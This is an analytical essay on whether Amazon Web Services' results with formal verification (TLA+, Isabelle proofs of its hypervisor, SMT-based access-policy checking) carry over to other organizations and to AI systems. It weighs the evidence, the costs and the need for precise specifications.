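# Whether Amazon Web Services' success with formal methods generalizes to other organizations and to AI systems

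## What AWS verified and what it would mean for the result to generalize

Formal methods are techniques that use mathematical logic to describe and check software or hardware. Researchers have worked on them for more than half a century, but for most of that time industry used them only in a few fields, such as aerospace and processor design, where a single error can be very expensive. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and data storage over the internet, began using them on its cloud software in 2011. The company reports that they have prevented serious faults from reaching customers, made its systems faster and repaid their cost. Whether other organizations can expect the same results, and whether the approach would work for artificial intelligence, depends on what AWS did, which was several rather different things, and on how far outsiders can rely on its own account.

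The case for formal methods starts from the limits of testing. Amazon Science's *A gentle introduction to automated reasoning* gives the example of a one-line function that compares x + y with y + x for two 32-bit whole numbers. Testing every pair would take about 18 quintillion runs, or more than 1,360 years on the author's machine, but school algebra shows at once that the two sums are always equal. Formal verification applies that kind of reasoning to real systems, proving mathematically that a system meets its specification in every case the model covers. Faults outside the model are still possible. A proof about source code, for example, does not rule out a faulty compiler or processor, so Amazon Science does not expect testing to disappear.

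### The basic vocabulary

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do, and engineers check the system against it. For a bank transfer, it might require that if the sender's account holds at least the amount sent, the two balances add up to the same total after the transfer as before. A program that moves no money would also meet this requirement. This difference between what the specification requires and what people want the system to do is a specification gap, and proving that the program meets the specification does not close it.

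Model checking means automatically exploring every state a model can reach to look for one that breaks a stated property. For a crossroads with two traffic lights, a model checker would follow every permitted change of the lights and look for a sequence that ends with both green. Real designs have far too many states to explore this way, so engineers usually check a small instance, such as one with a few servers, and judge that a mistake in the design would show up there too.

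An SMT solver is a program that checks whether any values can satisfy a logical formula about numbers, strings or bits. For "x is a whole number greater than 3 and less than 5", it returns 4. If the upper limit is 4 instead of 5, it reports that no solution exists. To prove that a bad event cannot happen, an engineer writes the event as a formula and runs the solver. The proof succeeds if the solver reports that no solution exists.

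A proof assistant is a program, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle/HOL, that checks every step of a proof written by a person or an AI model. To show that two even numbers have an even sum, for example, the user writes them as 2a and 2b and rewrites the sum as 2(a + b), and the program confirms that the laws of arithmetic allow the step. Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL* explains that people trust the result because typically only a small core of the program, the kernel, can create a theorem. The article also explains that the more a logical language can express, the less of the proving a machine can do alone, and that people still have to guide much of the work in the expressive logics that proof assistants use.

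Static analysis automatically examines code, without running it, for whole classes of error. For example, an analysis might trace every route by which a password could get from a login form into a log file. An analysis is sound if, within its stated assumptions, it never misses an error of the kind it looks for. Many useful tools give up soundness for speed or fewer false alarms.

### Four kinds of work

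AWS began by verifying designs. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe et al., 2015) describes the first big success, on DynamoDB, a database launched in January 2012 that replicates customers' data across several data centres. The engineer who created its replication scheme had already tested the code against lost, duplicated and reordered messages, and had written informal proofs that turned up several bugs. He then learned TLA+, a language for specifying concurrent and distributed designs, and wrote a detailed specification in a couple of weeks. Such a specification states what must always hold (for example, that no committed data ever disappears) and everything that may interfere, including crashes, network errors and operator mistakes. The model checker, running on ten of Amazon's cloud machines, found an interleaving of failures and recoveries that could lose data,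 a bug that design reviews, code reviews and long stress tests had all missed. The shortest sequence of events that triggered it had 35 steps.

Since 2019 AWS has also developed P, a language in which programmers describe a design as state machines that send each other messages. Brooker and Desai (2025), in *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services*, report that the team behind S3, the company's main storage service, used P when it changed the service so that a reader always sees the latest completed write. However, checking a design does not show that the code implements it. Engineers who meet TLA+ usually ask how anyone knows that it does, and Newcombe and colleagues reply that they do not know. A tool that AWS built in 2023 partly addresses this problem by comparing the logs of running systems with the P specification, but it covers only the executions that happened.

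A second body of work consists of proofs about the code itself, and the largest example concerns a hypervisor, the software that divides one physical computer into virtual machines for different customers. AWS moved the logic that keeps customers apart out of its existing hypervisor and into a small component, the Nitro Isolation Engine, which its engineers wrote in a restricted form of the Rust programming language. According to Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*, the models and proofs in Isabelle/HOL run to 330,000 lines. (An earlier announcement to researchers, *Nitro Isolation Engine*, gave around 260,000, so the proof has been growing.)

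Confidentiality, one of the properties in that proof, shows what such a specification looks like. The engineers make it precise enough for mathematics by imagining two machines that look identical to an outside observer and differ only in their private data. The proof must show that the machines still look identical after every step the software can take, which means the observer has learned nothing about the private data. The proof fails if any step copies even one private bit into a place the observer can see, because the machines could then look different.

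AWS calls the result the first formally verified cloud hypervisor, a generous label because the proof is still incomplete. Chong, Dockins and colleagues (2026) report that it covers the core operations for managing virtual machines, power management and part of fault handling, but not yet the management of attached devices or interrupts. Saidi notes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proofs also assume a correct Rust compiler and correct hardware. AWS has done similar work on cryptography, where a proof enabled an optimized version of RSA encryption with up to 94% more throughput on one of its processors.

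AWS customers also use formal methods, mostly without noticing. They control access to their data by writing policies, which are lists of statements that allow or deny requests, and people can misunderstand even a short policy they wrote themselves. Suppose one statement allows requests from networks A and B, another allows requests from organization 2, and a third denies anything from network B unless it comes from organization 1. A member of organization 2 who connects through network B satisfies both permissions but is still refused. An AWS tool, Zelkova, translates the policy and a question about it, such as "can the general public read this?", into a logical formula, runs several SMT solvers on it at once and uses the first answer. Customers write no specification and often only tick a box. Within five years, usage grew from a thousand solver calls a day to a billion. Zelkova checks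 the policy as written; a separate proof effort covers the engine that enforces it.

Lightweight formal methods, the last of the four, use some of the same ideas without fully proving the code correct. In *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node*, Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues (2021) compared the behaviour of ShardStore, new storage software for S3, with a much simpler reference model. They report that the checks kept 16 issues out of production, but add that passing the checks does not prove the code has no bugs.

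### Who produced the evidence

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Amazon employees writing about their own company's work, and the company sells security. None of it includes a control group, such as a second team building DynamoDB without TLA+ so that the bugs in both versions could be counted. Newcombe and colleagues write that they would not have found certain bugs by other means. As the judgement of experienced engineers, that claim has some value, but nobody measured it.

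Selection bias is probably the larger problem. By 2015, seven teams had used TLA+ on ten systems, all with good results. Engineers from entry level upwards had learned enough to use it in two to three weeks, some of them on evenings and weekends. Engineers who study a mathematical language in their free time are not a random sample of programmers. Ten years later, in explaining why AWS wanted P, Brooker and Desai write that many engineers struggled to become productive with TLA+ once its use spread beyond the initial teams. Both accounts can be true, but a manager who read about the method in 2015 had only the favorable one. AWS presumably also started some projects and quietly dropped them, and a company has little reason to write those up.

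Outside researchers have not supplied the missing evidence. In *Software is Infrastructure*, Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues (2025) explain that this is hard because a bug fixed in time leaves almost nothing to measure, unlike a failure, which leads to an investigation and financial costs. They rely instead on industrial success stories, including AWS's own statements about DynamoDB and about bolder optimization. An academic paper that cites the AWS result may therefore be repeating the company's own account.

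Hall (1990) made the same complaint in *Seven Myths of Formal Methods*, observing that there was little published evidence for either side and that much of the talk rested on assertion. Fenton, in a book review titled *Critical burden of being correct*, thought industry would adopt the methods only after a body of evidence had shown their worth in economic and quality terms. Formal methods also had a celebrated company story then, IBM's use of the specification language Z on CICS, one of its large commercial products. The story was prominent enough that Finney and Fenton (1996) devoted a paper, *Evaluating the effectiveness of Z*, to the claims people made about it.

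How much this damages the AWS record depends on the claim. The 35-step failure in DynamoDB's design needs no control group, since anyone with the model can replay it. Machine-checked proofs are even stronger evidence, because the check gives the same result whoever wrote or funded the proof. Isabelle is free, and Amazon Science reports that a quarter-million-line version of the Nitro proof ran in half an hour on an ordinary laptop. But outsiders need the proof files to run the check themselves. AWS has published the proof code for Cedar, its language for access rules. Saidi announces a plan to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs for the Nitro Isolation Engine, but until that happens, the most impressive item in the record rests on the company's word. Even after a successful inspection, reviewers would still have the harder job of deciding whether the specification describes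 the right behavior.

The evidence for comparative claims is much weaker. AWS staff report excellent returns, but nothing they have published shows what the same money would have achieved if spent on extra testing or simpler designs. The RSA speed-up, for example, came from better code, and anyone with the right processor can measure it. The claim that AWS could not responsibly have deployed this code without a proof is a counterfactual. It is plausible, because cryptographic code is easy to get wrong, but it comes from the people who did the proving.

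Some of the most useful evidence comes from admissions the authors had no incentive to make. Newcombe and colleagues concede that they cannot verify that code matches its design, and they warn that results may differ with other tools and in other fields. Bornholt and colleagues describe a bug that their checks should have caught but a human reviewer found instead. These admissions make the engineering claims easier to believe, but they do not supply the missing comparison.

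### Three claims inside "generalizes"

Someone who holds that the AWS result generalizes may mean any of the following:

1. Another organization could do the work.
2. The work would pay there.
3. It would give the same assurance there.

Formal verification is clearly possible outside AWS. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, proved its code correct in Isabelle/HOL well before AWS began on its hypervisor, and the AWS team names them as an inspiration. It is less clear whether ordinary companies can do the same. Brooker and Desai name the steep learning curve and the need for specialized expertise as the main barriers, and note that even good universities rarely teach the basics. The condition of the code matters too. AWS could carve out a small component and avoid the features of Rust that make proofs hard. A company with a twenty-year-old product and no budget for a rewrite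 would have much less freedom to choose what code it verifies.

Byron Cook, who leads automated reasoning at Amazon, told Werner (2026) in *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* that the work gets funding because customers ask for it, and that this was not so at his previous employers. Other organizations may also lack this customer demand.

Another organization could find formal methods feasible and profitable without getting the same assurance as AWS. A start-up might spend two weeks on a TLA+ model and find a serious design error, which would make the work a success. But it would still have no guarantee about its code, and nothing like the Nitro proof, even though both companies could truthfully say that they use formal methods. So evidence for one of the three claims should not automatically count as evidence for the others.

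AI systems and the code they write can be formally verified only if someone can specify what they should do. AI-written code raises no new difficulty in principle, because if people can specify what a program should do, the proof doesn't depend on who wrote it. AI agents, meaning AI models that carry out tasks by calling software tools, are a more mixed case. Engineers can write down rules about observable behaviour, such as Cook's examples that calls to two procedures must strictly alternate, or that a bank's agents must never pass information between its consumer and investment arms. But nobody has an equivalent formula for good advice about zoning law, another task Cook mentions, or for what counts as a pedestrian in a camera image, and a learned model's whole job may be a task like these.

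Even where rules exist, people may disagree about what they mean. Cook counts this among the biggest challenges in the field. One of his examples is Amazon's own effort to settle the exact meaning of AWS access policies, which were written in a formal language that Amazon alone controlled.

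## How scale and security revenue pay for a proof

A proof costs about the same whether the verified code runs on ten machines or on a million, so AWS can spread the cost over far more use than most organizations could. AWS has published only some of the figures needed to determine how much of its success this explains.

### A break-even condition

A proof pays for itself over the life of a component if

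P + U × T < (L + S) × T

| Symbol | Meaning | What makes it larger |
|---|---|---|
| P | One-time cost of the specification and proof | A longer specification, more intricate code |
| U | Yearly cost of repairing the proof when the code changes | Frequent or far-reaching changes |
| L | Yearly expected loss that the proof prevents | More runs, a higher chance of failure per run, costlier failures |
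| S | Yearly savings that the proof makes possible | A larger computing bill, more engineering time saved |
| T | Years the component stays in use | A product that lasts |

The payback time is P / (L + S − U). If upkeep exceeds the yearly benefit, the proof never pays back its cost. The formula slightly understates the payback time because it ignores interest, and the cost comes first while the benefits arrive over years.

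P and U do not depend on how many machines run the code, but L and the part of S that comes from cheaper computing both grow with the number of machines and customers.

A hypothetical example shows how much scale matters. A company spends $900,000 on a proof that lets it release code with 40% higher throughput. The same work now needs 1/1.4 of the machine time, so computing costs fall by about 29%. If the company had been spending $5 million a year to run the code, it saves about $1.43 million a year and recovers its money in under eight months. If it had been spending $5,000 a year, it saves about $1,430 a year and takes about 630 years to recover its money. Upkeep of $50,000 a year would add about a week in the first case, and in the second the company would never recover its money.

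The bill in this example covers only the work that the verified code does. If a company spends $5 million a year on computing but only 2% of that on encryption, its encryption bill is $100,000 a year, and the savings from a faster encryption routine would take more than 31 years to cover the cost of its proof. Over a ten-year life with no upkeep, the break-even bill is $315,000 a year. Probably few companies spend that much on a single routine, though plenty spend it on computing as a whole.

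### The cost of a proof

The best-documented figures for P come from seL4, the verified operating-system kernel. According to *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, the project took about 25 person-years for 8,700 lines of C. That total includes design, documentation, programming, new research and tools. The proof doesn't cover 1,200 lines that start the system up. The developers' paper, *seL4*, puts the proof alone at about 20 person-years, with nine spent on tools and libraries and 11 on the kernel itself. The developers expected a second kernel of the same kind to need six person-years of proof and eight in all, which is twice what a standard estimating tool predicts for ordinary development.

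Estimates of how much more verified software costs than ordinary engineering vary with the comparison. microkerneldude's *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a post on a blog from the seL4 team, gives a cost of under $400 per line excluding one-off tools, which is two to three times the cost of Pistachio, an unverified kernel from a similar university setting. *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2017), puts the factor at about five. The team also maintains that the proof cost less than traditional certification to a high security grade, but the size of that saving is doubtful. *Proof Statistics* estimates the cost of certification at $8.7 million, using a rule of thumb of $1,000 per line, whereas slides by Heiser (2009) give $87 million, against $6 million for the seL4 project.

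The size of a proof depends more on the size of the specification than on the size of the code. microkerneldude's *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025) illustrates this with a function that sorts a list of numbers. Proving that the output is in order is fairly easy, but a function that always returned 0, 1, 2 and so on would pass. A full specification also requires the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times, which makes the proof much longer even though the code is unchanged. The post cites a study by Matichuk and colleagues, who found that the size of a proof grows with the square of the size of the statement it proves, so doubling the specification would roughly quadruple the proof.

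Small, separate components therefore take the least work to verify. If engineers could split a system into four equal and independent parts, each part would need a sixteenth of the original work, and the total would fall to a quarter. The post calls this argument vastly over-simplified, because engineers must also prove that the parts work together. According to the post, splitting would probably not help with seL4 at all, because almost everything in that kernel depends on everything else.

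Upkeep is harder to predict. The seL4 developers found that local optimizations needed little new proof. Adding a simple new system call took a day to design and program and less than a person-week to verify. But one change to how the kernel handles permissions, which touched less than 5% of the code, took about a person-year to reverify, or 17% of the original proof effort, because it broke assumptions the rest of the proof relied on. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) lists this episode among the reasons formal methods have struggled to have practical impact. At the same rate, each such change to the $900,000 proof in the example would cost about $153,000. In return, the developers save the work of fixing implementation bugs in the verified code.

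Some proofs are much cheaper than seL4's. Amazon Science's *How to integrate formal proofs into software development* describes how one full-time verification engineer and two interns, working with the development team, covered 171 entry points in nine modules of a library that several other AWS libraries use. Like seL4's, these proofs rest on assumptions.

### What AWS saves

The clearest measurement of S is from the RSA encryption work. According to Amazon Science's *Formal verification makes RSA faster*, the new code raised the number of signatures per second on AWS's Graviton2 processor from 299 to 541 for 2,048-bit keys, from 95 to 127 for 3,072-bit keys and from 42 to 81 for 4,096-bit keys. These gains range from 33% to 94%, so the processor time per signature fell by between a quarter and almost a half.

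The Graviton2 processor can do about ten additions in the time one multiplication takes. The engineers therefore chose an algorithm that replaces some multiplications with additions, and moved some of the remaining multiplications to an otherwise idle part of the processor. This made the code harder to check by eye. For each routine, they wrote a specification and proved in HOL Light, a proof assistant, that the machine code meets it. The specification for a multiplication routine, for example, requires that if memory holds the numbers a and b at the start, it holds a × b at the end and nothing outside the permitted locations has changed. The proof does not cover whether the code's running time leaks information about the secret key, so the engineers rely on coding rules and separate checks for that.

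Only part of this gain belongs in S, because AWS could also release fast cryptographic code without a proof. AWS's *An unexpected discovery*, a post by Byron Cook, explains that before the company used proofs, such optimizations often went through months of review. The benefit of the proof is therefore the review time it saved, the earlier release, and any optimization that reviewers would have refused. The need for a proof also limited how far the engineers could optimize the code. Using a tool that reorders instructions automatically, they measured gains of 95% to 120% for two of the key sizes, but they left this version out of the library because they found it hard to verify.

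Cook's other example is the engine that decides whether to allow each request to AWS. It handles over 1.2 billion requests a second, and the verified version is 50% faster than the one it replaced. According to *Formally verified cloud scale authorization*, AWS decided to verify the engine in 2019, when growth had made it harder to keep it both fast and correct. The verified engine was a new implementation, though, and a rewrite might have made it faster even without a proof. AWS believes its engineers would not have made the same changes without a proof, but as with the RSA code, nobody can test that belief or calculate how much of the 50% came from the proof.

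### Rare errors at scale

Scale affects L even more directly. In *Project C2*, Brooker (2026) recalls that an error with a one-in-a-million chance happened a few times a second on AWS in 2015, and writes that such errors now happen thousands of times a second. The authorization engine alone handles 1.2 billion requests a second, so it would produce 1,200 such errors a second. A company with a million requests a day would see the same error about once a day, and one with 10,000 requests a day would see it about once every hundred days.

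The cost depends on the error. Cook describes a bug in S3's index whose cause the engineers could not find for some time. It did not harm customers, because the system recovered automatically every time. A bug that destroys data is more harmful, because automatic recovery cannot bring the data back. A company that sells physical products may have to recall them over a single design error, as Intel did with its Pentium processor.

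AWS has not published the cost of the failures that its proofs prevent, so nobody outside the company can put a figure on L. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that software failures cost the United States $1.56 trillion in 2022, but that total cannot stand in for L because it does not show how many of the failures a proof would have caught. Users also bear much of the loss, and a supplier deciding whether to pay for a proof will count only the part it bears itself through refunds, repairs and lost business.

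### Customers who buy on trust

A proof can also bring in money for a company that sells security. If R is the yearly profit on sales the company would not have made without the proof, the right-hand side of the condition becomes (L + S + R) × T. Cloud customers put their data on machines they cannot inspect and often share with strangers, so they must buy largely on trust. Cook writes that the more AWS proves about its infrastructure, the more compelling the cloud becomes to "security-obsessed customers".

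R could easily be the largest term. Suppose a bank moves to a provider because of a proof and spends $10 million a year there, and the provider makes a tenth of that in profit. The profit from this one customer would cover the $900,000 cost of the proof in under 11 months. These figures are again invented, and AWS has not named a contract that it won this way. Cook has said elsewhere that customers ask for the work. This is evidence of demand, but a customer who asks for a proof may still sign the contract without one.

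The seL4 developers tried to raise the return on their proof in another way. Klein and colleagues explain that they kept the kernel general enough for many kinds of system, from servers to aircraft, so that one proof could serve all of them. But the kernel and its proofs are open source, so the people who benefit need not pay, and research funding covered the cost of the proof.

### What clients told Galois

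Mike Dodds looked for buyers outside companies like AWS on many sales calls for Galois, which carries out formal-methods projects for clients. In Galois' *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods*, he writes that most of the calls came to nothing because he could not find a project that would have helped the client. Dodds also thinks in terms of a break-even line, which differs from client to client. He believes engineers who avoid formal methods are mostly judging the costs and benefits of their own systems sensibly, not acting out of ignorance or conservatism, and that many proofs are not worth the money.

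Many of these clients had "priced in" their bugs, meaning that they had learned to live with a certain number and saw almost no value in having fewer. To Dodds's surprise, this was true even of some companies that make high-assurance systems. One of his colleagues spoke to a leader at such a company, who believed that its product was already more reliable than the competition and that reliability did not affect sales anyway. The company was more troubled by compliance testing, because its engineers had to write millions of tests by hand before it could sell the product. For this client, R was close to zero for correctness but very large for a certificate. It might have been interested in a proof if the certifier had agreed to accept one in place of the tests.

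Proofs also deliver their benefits late, whereas a few new tests will probably find a few bugs straight away. Clients would ask what they could get for a certain number of months and dollars, and often Galois could only offer to write some definitions. When Dodds suggested four times as long and eight times as much money, most clients did not call back. The work a proof takes is also hard to predict. For AWS LibCrypto, the company's cryptographic library, Galois first proved a result for a set of fixed key sizes and then one for keys of any size. The two results looked almost the same, but the second took nearly as much work as the first.

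A company should use cheaper techniques before proof, so L in the break-even condition should count only the losses that would remain after code review, automated tests and feeding programs random inputs. Dodds met many potential clients with small test suites or no code reviews, and more tests would have helped them more than a proof. He calls a proof that comes after all of this "gold plating". His example is AWS LibCrypto, whose code derived mostly from an older library that experts had analysed and audited for years. He thinks that saving proof for last limits the market to a few security-critical components at the most cautious and best-funded organizations. Even a company with a million machines should start with its tests if they are poor.

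Dodds gives no figures, and one company's sales calls may not represent industry as a whole. Still, people who contact Galois are presumably more interested in formal methods than most, so it is telling that so few of them became clients. His account grew out of a talk he gave in late 2024, and costs have changed since then. Jane Street, a trading firm that for 25 years thought formal methods were not worth the cost, has decided to build a formal methods team because of AI coding tools.

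### How the caveats disappear

Even a willing buyer may not understand what a proof covers. For AWS LibCrypto, Galois drew up a page of 30 or 40 caveats explaining what the proofs mean. Dodds describes how such caveats tend to vanish as people pass a result on, though nobody intends to deceive. Galois gives the client's engineers technical results with technical caveats. The engineers simplify both for their chief technology officer, who passes on only the results, and the publicity department then announces that the system has no bugs. Three months later, somebody finds a serious bug that the proof never covered, and everyone is angry with Galois. A manager who calculated the break-even condition from that announcement would have greatly overestimated L.

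The figure for the effort spent on seL4 has also been repeated without its caveats. Jane Street gives the 25 person-years as the effort "to verify" 8,700 lines, but the figure includes design, programming and tools, and not all of those lines have a proof. A 2012 article claimed that verified software costs 25 times as much to develop as software without verification, testing or quality assurance. A contributor to the seL4 mailing list suspected that this number came from the 25 person-years.

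### Methods that need no fleet

Dodds's experience is weaker evidence about cheaper methods, because an engineer can learn TLA+ from a tutorial and check a design without calling Galois. Engineers at AWS took two to three weeks to do this. If an engineer's time costs $4,000 a week, P is about $12,000, and avoiding one redesign could cover that even for a system that runs on a handful of machines.

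*How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* describes an algorithm with a bug that came to light only after months of testing. An engineer spent two weeks learning TLA+ and modelling the algorithm, and the model checker then found the bug in seconds. The speed proves little, because he already knew there was a bug to find. The check of the team's fix is better evidence. The team had designed and reviewed the fix, but when the engineer added it to the model, the checker showed that the problem could still occur in another way. The team then proposed a stronger fix, which passed.

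Brooker (2024), in *Formal Methods*, gives two reasons why early design work of this kind should save money. Programmers usually start building before they have finished designing, so a mistake in the design means rewriting code. And once customers use an interface, they come to depend on every detail of how it behaves, which makes later changes very expensive. Neither saving depends much on the number of machines. Brooker excludes software whose requirements keep changing with users' wishes, such as websites and pricing rules, and this category includes a great deal of commercial software.

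AWS also reports that its engineers work faster. Cook writes that they used to improve the S3 index three or four times a year and, with a formal specification, now do so every one to two months. Brooker and Desai attribute faster development to all of the company's correctness work, which includes fuzzing, simulation and fault injection. AWS expanded all three over the same 15 years, and nobody has published figures that separate their effect from that of formal methods.

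Reid, Church and colleagues propose a stricter standard in *Towards making formal methods normal* (2020). Most of them worked at Google, and they estimated informally that far fewer than 1% of developers use formal verification. They argue that to change this, a tool's benefits must outweigh the effort of using it within each week, because developers will not risk more time than that on something they doubt. They add that much verification would fail the same test over a month or even a year. TLA+ also fails the weekly test, at least the first time an engineer uses it, since getting any result takes two or three weeks.

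### What practitioners report

Survey evidence from beyond AWS and Galois partly supports both sides. Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2020), in *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*, questioned 216 practitioners and researchers. The respondents intended to use formal methods more than they had before, which Gleirscher and Marmsoler take as a sign that they found them useful. But their answers about obstacles suggested that they did not find them easy to use, and the main problems included skills, education and the difficulty of scaling up. These are the opinions and intentions of people who chose to answer a questionnaire about formal methods, and they may not act on those intentions.

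Other surveys report similar obstacles. *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase* (2026) lists the barriers that experts name most often: engineers lack training, academic tools have no professional maintenance, and the methods are hard to learn and do not fit into industrial design processes. *A Systematic Literature Review on a Decade of Industrial TLA+ Practice* (2024) confirms that TLA+ finds deep bugs, but reports a steep learning curve and difficulty deciding what to leave out of a model. Most engineers may therefore need more than AWS's two to three weeks to learn TLA+. The review draws on published accounts, so it has the same selection bias as AWS's own record.

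None of these surveys measured financial costs. The closest is a 2009 survey of 62 industrial projects. Three times as many respondents said formal methods had shortened their project as said they had lengthened it, although several noted that the specification phase took longer. This supports AWS's claim about speed with evidence from many organizations. But about 85% of the responses came from projects whose staff already had experience with formal methods. The survey is therefore weak evidence of what a team of beginners would spend, which is the cost that matters to most companies.

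## Why verification needs stable interfaces with a precise specification

Software can be proved correct only if someone can state what the proof should establish. In Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, Mike Dodds distinguishes software that is expensive to verify from software that is difficult to verify. Verifying GCC, a widely used compiler, would be extremely expensive, but researchers know how to verify a compiler because they have already verified one, CompCert. For a web browser, nobody knows what theorem to prove. Dodds expects that if AI makes proofs cheap, people will quickly verify every compiler and small operating-system kernel, then get stuck because they lack specifications for other software. On this view, AWS succeeded largely because it chose targets with clear boundaries and a settled definition of correct behavior.

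### What makes a specification useful

According to Dodds, the most useful formal specifications often have five characteristics:

- They are mathematically clean, so a few fairly simple mathematical ideas are enough to write them.
- They are easy to reason about, so people and tools can study the specification instead of the system.
- They are encapsulated, which means that a clear boundary separates the system from its surroundings and the specification describes what happens there.
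- The system's designers and users broadly agree that it should match the specification.
- They are stable under change, so a new version of the system needs only small changes to the specification.

The multiplication routine in AWS's RSA code has all five. Its specification is little more than a line of arithmetic, its inputs and output have known places in memory, and nobody disputes what a × b should be. The specification also stays the same when engineers rewrite the routine for a faster processor. A processor's instruction set, the list of operations a chip makes available to software, comes close to having all five for similar reasons.

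In *Formal Methods at Scale*, Dodds, Launchbury and Magill explain why cryptographic code was a good target for Galois's proofs of s2n, an AWS library that encrypts internet traffic. Public standards specify the algorithms clearly, the code is limited in size, has clear interfaces and rarely changes, and failures have severe security consequences. Those consequences make a proof valuable, while the other four properties make it feasible or easier to maintain. AWS reruns the proofs after every change to the code. The engineers who edit the code usually could not repair a broken proof, but this approach is practical because the proofs often still work after a change.

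Both lists are drawn from projects that worked, so they cannot show that a target without these features would have failed. *Proofs in the Wild* (Dodds, 2024) ranks targets by how hard they are to specify, from cryptographic algorithms and operating systems through document formats to web browsers and conversational AI. Dodds knows of industrial examples only at the first two levels. He also concedes that compilers and kernels are easy to specify only with today's tools, which took half a century to develop.

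### Turning an access policy into a formula

AWS's access policies are easy to specify because of how the company designed the language. An example from Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, shows how the translation works. A lecturer stores an exam and its answers in S3 under this policy:

- Allow anyone to read any file in the folder cs240.
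- Deny students permission to read cs240/Answer.pdf.

Every request has a user p, an action a and a file r. Zelkova, AWS's policy checker, translates the policy into a formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows:

(a = read and r is in cs240) and not (p = student and a = read and r = cs240/Answer.pdf)

Suppose the lecturer wants to know whether any outsider can get in, meaning anyone who is neither a student nor a teaching assistant. That adds a condition:

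p ≠ student and p ≠ assistant

An SMT solver then looks for values that make both lines true. One solution is p = visitor, a = read and r = cs240/Answer.pdf. The file is in the folder, and the exception does not apply because the visitor is not a student. The policy therefore lets everyone except the students read the answers.

The lecturer could write a stricter policy:

- Allow students to read cs240/Exam.pdf.
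- Allow teaching assistants to read cs240/Exam.pdf and cs240/Answer.pdf.

Its formula has one alternative for each statement:

(p = student and a = read and r = cs240/Exam.pdf) or (p = assistant and a = read and (r = cs240/Exam.pdf or r = cs240/Answer.pdf))

The first alternative holds only if p is a student and the second only if p is an assistant, but the condition about outsiders rules out both. The solver finds no solution, which proves that the policy refuses every possible request from an outsider, including requests for files that do not exist yet.

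A customer writes the requirement as a second policy, and Zelkova checks that this policy permits everything the customer's actual policy permits. Customers therefore do not have to learn another language to state what they want.

Several features of the policy language make this possible. A policy allows a request if at least one allow statement matches and no deny statement does, regardless of the number or order of statements. The language has no loops or arithmetic. A policy can compare two numbers but cannot add them or measure the length of a piece of text. Wildcards, which stand for any characters, still make the problem very hard in the worst case, and AWS had to extend a solver to handle patterns on which the standard solvers sometimes never finished. Such cases are rare. In a random sample of a million checks that had a solution, the extended solver was the fastest only 525 times.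 Zelkova answers 99% of questions within 160 milliseconds and returns "unknown" if the solvers run out of time.

AWS does not know whom its customers trust, so it had to define "public" mathematically before it could offer a one-click check for public access. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024) explains that the definition identifies the small set of accounts, networks and users that a policy trusts, and treats any access beyond that set as public. Network addresses complicated the definition, because counting each address as a separate party could make a policy look public. The AWS team behind a related service also found it hard to get users to specify what counts as correct, according to the summary of a conference talk, *One-click Automated Reasoning in Amazon Web Services* (2020).

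Other companies can benefit from the same language. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes how Stedi, a software company that uses AWS, translated the policy language for Microsoft's Z3 solver. Stedi built its own checker to prove that its staff could never reach customers' data, but it did not have to invent a precise language for permissions.

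### Recovering a specification from old code

The engine that enforces these policies was harder to verify, because nobody had written a precise specification of it. *Formally verified cloud scale authorization* notes that most earlier verification projects implemented a published standard, such as a programming language or a cipher. The AWS team had only semiformal documentation and a Java program that had been in use for about a decade. More than 200 AWS services relied on that program, so the team treated its behaviour as correct. Building a verified replacement took four years. The team spent about a third of its effort on the specification, code and proofs, a third on generating Java, and a third on testing.

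The engineers first wrote a specification that a computer could run, based on the old code and its documentation. Its top level is short: refuse the request if a deny statement matches, otherwise allow it if an allow statement matches, and otherwise refuse it. Details such as how wildcards match were harder. The team ran the specification and the old engine on the same inputs and compared the answers. Random inputs were of little use because almost no random request matches a policy, so both programs would refuse it. The engineers therefore wrote generators that produced policies and requests likely to match. About three person-months of this work exposed 13 differences, which the team corrected. The team also proved 52 statements that should follow from the specification, for example that a deny always overrides an allow.

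The team then wrote a new implementation in Dafny, because verification tools for Java did not handle the old code's exceptions and changing data well. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier that passes much of the proving to an SMT solver. For essentially every function in the specification, the engineers wrote an efficient version and proved that it gives the same result on all inputs. For example, the specification of wildcard matching is only a few lines long, but running it can take exponential time. The efficient version is 220 lines long, and half of those lines are there only to help the proof. In total, 2,751 lines of implementation needed 11,570 lines of specification and proof. Another 1,557 lines describe how Java's standard libraries behave, and the proof assumes these descriptions are correct.

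The proofs were also fragile. Most changes to the code or tools broke at least one proof, often for no obvious reason, and this delayed releases by up to 14 days. The team made the weakest proofs more robust by relying less on automation. This lengthened the proofs in the module that handles text from 300 lines to 1,100. Across the project, fragile proof conditions fell from 41 to four.

The finished engine had to be in Java, and the engineers who ran the old one wanted to be able to read the code. Dafny's standard compiler produced Java that was slow and hard to follow, so the team wrote its own compiler, which translates a restricted part of Dafny almost line by line, and used it to generate 3,303 lines of Java. They tested this compiler extensively and fixed several bugs but did not prove it correct, so the guarantee for the Java code depends partly on testing.

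Throughout 2023, AWS ran the new engine alongside the old one on production requests, starting with 0.1% of them and eventually covering all. The comparison exposed seven more mismatches. In one case the team had left milliseconds out of dates, reasoning that policy changes take seconds to spread through the cloud. The old engine kept the milliseconds, so the two engines sometimes reached different decisions. All seven mismatches came from errors or omissions in the specification, which the proof could not have caught.

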